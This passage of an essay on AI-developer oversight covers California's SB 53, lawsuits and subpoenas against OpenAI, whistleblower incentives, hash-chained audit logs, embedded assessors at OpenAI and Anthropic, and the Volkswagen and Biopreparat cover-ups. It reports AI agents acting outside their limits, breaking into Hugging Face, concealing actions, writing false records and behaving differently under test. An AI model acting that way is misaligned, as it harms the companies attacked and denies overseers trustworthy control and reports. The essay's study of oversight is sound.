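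SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This exception might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, because it covers only statements. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the Midas Project could do no more than publicise its case. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December.

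The state has instead used older and broader laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes two claims, that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and that it created a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

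The state's choice of law makes sense if the aim is to change how OpenAI works. The state wants a judge to order new practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and SB 53's penalty clause offers neither. The fines alone could be trivial. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted a violation for each person deceived by a misleading statement.

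Bonta's office also says that nobody knows the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the office is encouraging anyone with relevant information to come forward. SB 53 protects covered employees who respond if they reasonably believe that their information shows a catastrophic danger or a breach of the transparency rules, but it does not give contractors the same assurance.

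In an earlier lawsuit, Florida accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If the case goes to trial, those warnings may become evidence.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers. Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, relaying Reuters, calls this the first formal US enforcement action to examine agents that act outside their limits. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and later that month demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety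 probe* (2026). It is relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that these inquiries are growing as companies begin to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump.

Investigators can use a subpoena to obtain facts that no employee has volunteered, as the figure of 80 incidents suggests. But they have to know what to ask for, and both governments started asking after another company made a breach public.

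### Do protection and rewards bring reports?

In the evaluator's inequality, she valued reporting at 30 and put the harm to her career at 60. Legal protection lowers that harm. If she has a 50% chance of winning a retaliation case, and winning would repair 80% of the damage, the expected harm falls to 60 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 36. This is still more than 30, so she stays silent. Adding a 10% chance of a reward worth 100 to her raises the value of reporting to 40, so she reports. Without legal protection, the reward would not be enough, because 40 is less than 60.

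The best-known evidence comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. By their count, employees exposed 17%, more than the auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), whose job was to expose fraud. The media and industry regulators exposed 13% each.

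In 82% of the cases that named the employee who reported the fraud, that person alleged being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Congress strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers in 2002, but the study found no sign that employees exposed a larger share of frauds afterwards. This is weak evidence that protection fails, because only about two years of the data came after the change.

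Money seemed to matter more. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare companies receive much of their revenue from the government, so their staff can often use the Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in industries where such rewards were usually unavailable. Healthcare may also differ in other ways. For example, a nurse may be able to spot a false bill more easily than a bank clerk can spot a false valuation. The study also could not include undiscovered frauds.

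Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, dealt with the first problem by studying only the False Claims Act. A successful whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the Justice Department joins the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about who qualifies, so the expected reward for similar information has varied between regions and over time. Where rulings made rewards more attractive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits.

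California would struggle to copy this. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward would be at most $300,000. An evaluator with several million dollars in shares could lose far more if her report delayed a launch or led to her losing her job. Such rewards would work better with penalties as large as Europe's. The Afghan experiment, in which payment made some staff less willing to report colleagues, is another reason for caution, although a report about a company's launch need not accuse a colleague.

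### The objection about frivolous claims

Employers object that protection and rewards will attract baseless reports from people who want money or have a grudge. Each baseless report takes investigators' time, and at an AI developer it may also reveal confidential details of a model to more people.

Dey and colleagues' results count against the claim that larger rewards mainly attract weak cases. With larger rewards, the Justice Department joined a larger share of cases and a larger share ended in a settlement, whereas an influx of weak cases should have lowered both shares. The department also spent longer investigating, which would be surprising if it had been receiving more obviously baseless cases.

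More reports can be worthwhile even if a smaller share of them are valid. Suppose rewards raise the number of reports from 10 to 20 a year and the number of valid ones from 6 to 10. The valid share drops from 60% to 50%, and the company investigates six more false alarms and finds four more real problems. If each false alarm costs $100,000 to check, the additional ones cost $600,000, or $150,000 for each additional real problem. That is cheap if even one of those problems is a model's ability to break into other companies' systems.

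SB 53 offers no reward, so it gives people little reason to invent a danger for profit. A more realistic worry is that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work will file a report first and then claim retaliation. California's rules on proof would help her, since the employer needs clear and convincing evidence of its real reason. But she would still have to show that she had reasonable cause for the report and that it contributed to her dismissal, and even a temporary court order does not stop the company from disciplining her for unrelated conduct. The company will usually have the evidence it needs if her manager recorded the poor work months before the report, but the law is meant to make its defense difficult if the manager started keeping records only the week after.

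## Audit trails and outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

An audit trail is a record of who did, saw and decided what, and when, kept so that others can check it later. An employer who dismisses someone for poor work has a stronger case if it can prove when the manager wrote the notes. Similarly, if a company launches a model in March and it breaks into a hospital's network in June, investigators will want to know what staff had seen by March, and by June several people will have reason to remember it differently.

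### What to record about a finding

The evaluator in the California example got a model to take over a test server in 40 of 50 attempts, above her company's threshold of 30. Her team lead reran the test with weaker tools, and the model succeeded 12 times. A useful audit trail would contain both runs, each with the exact version of the model, the tools and instructions it had, the number of attempts, and the full output as well as the score. Anyone comparing them could then see why the scores differ. The version matters because a company may release a different version from the one tested, as Meta did with Maverick.

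The trail should also show who opened each result, what they decided and why. OpenAI has not published these details about the alert of 27 June. Written reasons help to separate mistakes from concealment, as NASA's signed approvals did for Vaughan in the Challenger case. If the team lead wrote that the first run used a tool no attacker would have, someone can check whether that is true.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) suggests also inspecting incident logs, which can show whether staff reviewed a warning quickly enough to prevent harm, and permission records, which can show who gave an AI agent access to more of the company's systems.

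### A three-entry log that exposes edits

A company can keep a complete record and change it later. One defence is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always produces the same hash, and even a small change almost certainly produces a different one. If the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash together, the entries form a chain.

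A toy version calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding 13 times the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First run, successes out of 50 | 40 | 7 × 0 + 13 × 40 = 520 | 520 |
| 2. Rerun with weaker tools, successes out of 50 | 12 | 7 × 520 + 13 × 12 = 3,796 | 796 |
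| 3. Launch decision (1 = approve, 0 = hold) | 1 | 7 × 796 + 13 × 1 = 5,585 | 585 |

Suppose the launch goes badly and someone changes the 40 to 20, which is below the threshold. The first fingerprint should now be 260, but the log still shows 520, which reveals the edit. If the editor corrects that fingerprint, the second should be 976, but the log shows 796. If the editor corrects that too, the third should be 845, but the log shows 585.

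An editor who controls the whole log can quickly recalculate every fingerprint, so the chain protects the record only if someone else holds a copy of a later fingerprint. If the company had sent 585 to an outside auditor on launch day, the auditor would notice that the log now ends in 845. The company also has to send fingerprints often, because the auditor can't detect changes to entries added since the last one was sent.

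The toy rule has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so someone editing the log could try false entries until one matched. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values and is designed to make such a search impractical. A real hash also reveals practically nothing about a detailed entry, so a company can give the hash to outsiders while keeping the entry secret.

### Tests, talk and wording that a log misses

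The chain shows whether an entry has changed, but not whether it was true when written, and it contains nothing about tests that nobody ran. An evaluator who expects an awkward result can skip the test, much like the supervisors in Bac and Kucuksenel's model who agree not to monitor. A company can make this harder by requiring staff to log each planned test before running it, so that a plan without a result stands out. An auditor can also compare the log with records of computing use. If the computers ran 60 evaluations and the log contains 58, someone has to explain the other two. This check depends on good records of computing use, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track it.

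Conversations are harder to recover than written records. If a team lead says "let's leave that one out" in a corridor, there is no log entry, and stricter logging may push more discussions into corridors or onto personal phones. Company lawyers may encourage this shift, because a court can sometimes compel a company to produce board minutes and incident reports once the company has shared them with an assessor.

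An entry can also be accurate but misleading. The team lead might record "12 of 50, standard configuration" when the tools were weaker than the ones the company normally uses. The hash would preserve this entry just as it would an honest one. A reviewer can catch the problem only if they know how people normally run such tests and can look at the first run.

### Six days with OpenAI's records

METR and Redwood Research had a chance to do this kind of checking after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they could examine. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July. They pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

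OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything the investigators read dated from its last week. They agreed to answer seven questions about the agents, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore reconstruct much of what the agents did, but their remit did not cover what OpenAI's staff had done with the early warnings.

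The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that tends to miss agents doing something else. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They estimated that their transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. Any auditor can use this check when a company chooses which documents to hand over, provided there is a second record to sample from.

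The records had another weakness: some that the agents had written were false, and the investigators could not rule out having missed others.

The investigators also had far too much to read, with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65 working years.

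The investigators gave most of this work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including errors that the investigators took some time to notice. Wijk and colleagues worried that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. This seems a serious weakness, though three people could not have covered the material in six days without such help. A model from a different developer would at least not have been reviewing its own conduct.

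The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also stated publicly that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves and have to rely on the investigators, who saw both versions.

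Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the short visits and the reliance on AI agents, and concludes that the study was incomplete. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The investigators had already made most of these criticisms themselves. Greenblatt wrote on X that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". But the investigators also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

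More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it could still lose access, and an assessor that needs to be invited back has some of the same reasons as an evaluator to soften a report.

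Another exercise at OpenAI that summer had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the company's monitoring system, and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organizations agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether a missing detail would have changed its meaning.

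### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic differently, by starting from the company's written argument that a risk is low and checking whether the evidence supports it. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk from models that automate AI research. It released its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how far the verdict depended on those changes.

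The second review, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, came out on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

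That verdict partly supports Anthropic and partly supports its critics. The reasoning matters more than the rating, because limited capability will stop being reassuring as the models improve. The review also shows why assessors need to see unredacted documents. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and after seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

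In the August investigation at OpenAI, investigators worked from raw records and could reconstruct events in detail, but they could not judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. METR could judge Anthropic's overall case, but a review that starts from a company's argument can easily miss a problem the company never thought to mention.

### Assessors with desks inside the company

Embedded assessors might find such problems because they work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The exercise uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR said some would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

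In October, Anthropic made a longer-term arrangement under which six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may still share architecture details case by case, after internal approval. The six also keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

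Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it thinks a redaction went too far. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive promised to give assessors "employee-like access". The agreements the company announced in November are narrower, and each of its four assessors has different terms. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

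| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of an internal risk team | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Independent, with redactions and possible delays |
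| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about models used only internally |
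| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", which neither side has defined | Some findings, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The restriction on Transluce may be the most important in the table, because outsiders already know least about models used only inside the company. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". But it will give its unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can complain to the committee directly about access or redactions, so OpenAI's directors will receive some evidence that has not passed through the company's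 managers. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which makes reasonable requests more awkward to turn down.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's Slack. She said employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that nobody has set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is reasonable for a pilot, but Anthropic had given METR far more access a month earlier.

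Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They compare the idea to US nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two inspectors, and to the largest US banks, where government examiners have a permanent presence. Those inspectors and examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

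### How a compliance review works

thezvi points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the job of a third-party compliance review. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this from a review of whether the framework is good enough, since a company can comply perfectly with a weak one.

The reviewer first turns the framework's promises into requirements someone can check. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale internal deployment", so the reviewer would have to get the company to choose a number, such as 500 users, or report that nobody can determine compliance. The reviewer could then ask for a list of every deployment above that number and look for a dated approval of the safeguards for each. If a reviewer had done this before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, OpenAI and the Midas Project might have had much less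 to dispute.

The reviewer then gathers evidence. Organisation charts and published policies show how the company is meant to work, and internal reports show how it puts the policies into practice. Interviews, monitoring systems and code help show what actually happens. Finally, the reviewer reports to management and the board. The company might agree in advance to delay a launch until it complies in the most important areas, which would give the review some force.

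No single type of firm is well suited to this work. The large accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little experience with frontier AI. METR and Apollo have the technical knowledge but, as of 2025, had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues (2025) suggest combining the two types of firm.

### Why staff hold back in interviews

A reviewer depends on employees to learn about anything that was never logged. Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves for the same reasons they don't report to managers, such as fear of retaliation and shared rewards from a launch. An employee may also think that her confidentiality agreement forbids an honest answer, and the company may worry that a record of her concern will later show it knew of a danger and did nothing.

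OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in 2026 probably made this worse. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, according to thezvi, and their former colleagues do not know exactly what OpenAI objected to. Apollo's terms create another problem, because asking OpenAI to confirm something an employee told Apollo could reveal that someone talked.

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they had not shared with senior management. A reviewer can encourage this by interviewing everyone on a team in private and asking them all the same questions, so that a manager who reads the report cannot easily tell who raised a problem. The company can help by telling staff in writing what they may discuss.

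### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and both had sought significant control over what those assessors could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. The best evidence on whether such arrangements distort findings comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, where plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit regular environmental audits. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor.

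About half of the 473 plants in the experiment kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent staff repeated some of the auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

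The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, repeat measurements and pay. It does show that an auditor with the right skills and equipment can produce worthless reports if the client chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois's law on annual audits forbids a fee that depends on the result, but the developer still hires the auditor, who may want the contract again next year.

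AI developers could not copy the Gujarat system exactly. Very few organisations can assess a frontier model, and Anthropic would not want to admit a randomly chosen assessor to its offices. METR also takes no payment from OpenAI, whereas Gujarat's auditors were originally paid by the firms they audited. But a state could choose from a short list of vetted assessors and pay them from a levy on developers. A second team could repeat a random tenth of the tests, as independent staff did in Gujarat. If the first team expected this, it would have less reason to accept a choice of tools or number of attempts that suited the company.

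Repeat tests work best when testing does not change the behavior being measured. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they detect a test, so two honest teams could get the same reassuring result and both be wrong.

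## How Volkswagen and the Soviet Union hid technical programmes

From 2009 to 2015, the Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States whose software changed how the engine ran when it detected an emissions test. Some of its engineers and managers had known about the software since 2006. The Soviet Union kept a much larger secret, a biological weapons programme, from the early 1970s until two of its senior scientists defected. Outsiders now know a good deal about who knew, who objected and how each secret came out, but they do not yet know as much about most disputes at AI developers.

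The main record of the Volkswagen case is the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017, in which the company accepted a detailed Statement of Facts as true. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, the statement draws heavily on an investigation that Volkswagen commissioned from the law firm Jones Day. The admissions are strong evidence because a company has little reason to admit crimes it did not commit, but Volkswagen did have reason to keep the blame low in its hierarchy. The six supervisors in the statement, identified only by the letters A to F, all ranked below the management board, and the statement leaves open what the board knew.

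### Software that detected the test

US regulators tested cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected that pattern and switched the engine to a mode that kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful pollutants, within the legal limit. On the road, the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

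The engineers started with an honest task. In 2006 they were designing a diesel engine for the American market, where stricter emissions limits would apply from 2007. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated on a larger engine partly to save luggage space. Their software made the car use less of the fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, so the fluid tank could be smaller.

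### Objections in 2006 and 2013

In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues by email that the Audi software they were borrowing was "pure" cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form for the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers, backed by their own supervisors, took their objections to Supervisor B, who ran engine development for the Volkswagen brand. They explained the software at a meeting in November, where Supervisor B decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

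In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. When they explained this to Supervisors A and E, each told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then improved the cheating by having the software check the angle of the steering wheel, because nobody turns the wheel on a dynamometer. Some employees objected again and asked their superiors to decide, and Supervisor A approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed it in existing cars during routine maintenance and told customers that the update would improve their cars.

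These warnings reached people with the authority to stop the project, as the two OpenAI employees' emails did. The Volkswagen objectors asked their superiors to decide, and the team then carried out the decision. Each year of work on the software probably also made staff less willing to report it, because anyone who had helped build it would have had to confess to their own part in a crime.

### How road tests exposed the gap

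In March 2014, Volkswagen staff learned of a West Virginia University study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. The researchers had measured emissions from three diesel cars on the road. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the official test's limit. The researchers found this using only the cars and suitable equipment, without an informant.

California's air regulator then asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions and ran tests of its own. Supervisors A, D and E decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told the regulator that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. The company kept this up for more than a year, until regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

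On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued the deception at a meeting with the regulator. The next day, an employee ignored the script and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. The employee's disclosure came 17 months after staff learned of the road tests, and probably would not have happened without those tests.

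### Forty employees delete their files

As Volkswagen prepared to confess, its lawyers drafted an order telling staff to keep relevant documents. Before the order went out, an in-house attorney told engineers that it was coming soon and that they should check what documents they had. Several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an outside engineering company to do the same. Supervisor A obtained a hard drive containing supervisors' emails and later asked an assistant to throw it away.

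Volkswagen recovered many of the files, and the deletions led to a separate charge of obstructing justice. The company also kept denying what regulators had not yet found. On 2 November 2015, it stated that its larger engines contained no forbidden software, but 17 days later Audi admitted that they did.

The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced the criminal and civil penalties, along with charges against six executives and employees. Volkswagen had also agreed to pay about $11 billion to compensate owners and reduce pollution. IAV, an engineering contractor that had played a minor role in the scheme, pleaded guilty to conspiracy and accepted a $35 million fine. According to the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV, the company did not disclose the scheme voluntarily and in time. People at both companies therefore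 knew about the scheme, but neither company reported it.

### Biopreparat and its civilian cover

A 1972 international convention banned biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that at about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a new generation of them using genetic engineering. Besides five military laboratories, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which was founded in 1974, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and supposedly made pharmaceuticals. The cover was plausible because a factory that can grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

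The Soviet state divided knowledge among the staff. Zilinskas explains that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about decisions made by a few party leaders and generals. But military scientists told Biopreparat colleagues about some of the plans while they worked together or relaxed. Historians later used these second-hand accounts to describe programmes such as Ferment, which developed weapons against people, and Ekology, which targeted animals and crops.

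### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Dawn reports that the military told neither the public nor the civilian authorities, and left local health officials to work out what to do.

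Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Inspectors burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, and posters warned people not to eat it. Many of the people who spread this explanation may have believed it. A plausible false story helps protect a secret because people who believe it can spread it without knowing anything they could leak.

In 1988, two Soviet physicians presented the story in the United States, describing 96 cases and 64 deaths. Several American scientists found it plausible but wanted more evidence, and in 1992 they were able to go to Sverdlovsk to look for it. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported their findings. One member of the team, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated victims in intensive care during the outbreak.

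Local medical officials told the team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. The team therefore pieced the outbreak together from other sources:

- a list of 68 dead that the government had drawn up to compensate their families
- gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims
- interviews with survivors and with relatives and friends of the dead
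- notes that pathologists had made on 42 autopsies.

They then mapped where 66 patients had probably been in the first week of April, and placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long that started at Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind had blown along that line for most of 2 April, but seldom during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had started army reserve classes next to the laboratory that day. Contaminated meat would not explain why the cases followed the path of the wind.

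The team estimated that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores. Meselson and colleagues counted 66 deaths, but witnesses put the number at about 105.

The KGB could take away hospital files, but the team had the graves, the families' memories and weather data from an archive in Colorado. The KGB still delayed the investigation by 13 years, because nobody could do this work without access to the city. In May 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that military work caused the outbreak.

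### The defections of Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior biologist at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed a programme ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed this account. Western newspapers had already reported the Sverdlovsk epidemic in 1980, and US agencies had blamed the laboratory. The defectors mainly revealed the programme's scale, which an outsider could not infer from one accident.

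According to Zilinskas, Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the convention, and he ordered it to stop. After Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials went back to describing it as purely defensive. The Soviet documents are still classified, and the military officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or to deny its purpose.

### The arithmetic of leaks

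People often dismiss the idea of a large secret by saying that someone would have talked. The simplest version of this argument multiplies probabilities. If each of N people leaks with probability p in a year, and they all decide independently, the secret lasts t years with probability

(1 − p)^(N × t)

Suppose each of 500 people has a 0.999 probability of keeping a secret for a year. The probability that all of them keep it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Over five years, that probability falls to about 0.08.

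In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) built a similar model and estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each secret came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
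| Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment for syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest estimate of the leak rate, which makes secrets look easier to keep. Even so, keeping the risk of exposure below 5% would limit a conspiracy to about 2,500 people over five years, or 125 over a century. A faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would almost certainly have come out within 3.7 years. Multiplying the leak rate by the number of people would reduce that to 1.8 years, but his formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know.

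Grimes's model fits these two cases poorly. If 30,000 people at Biopreparat had shared the secret, his lowest leak rate would give it only an 18% chance of lasting the 15 years from 1974 to 1989, and his highest would give it practically none. If the 40 people who deleted documents at Volkswagen were the only insiders, their secret had at least a 92% chance of lasting nine years. With 400 insiders, the chance would be between 43% and 99%, depending on the leak rate. Two cases cannot refute a probabilistic model, but they do point to what it omits. Grimes deliberately excluded discovery by outsiders, which is how Volkswagen was caught.

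### Objections to Grimes's model

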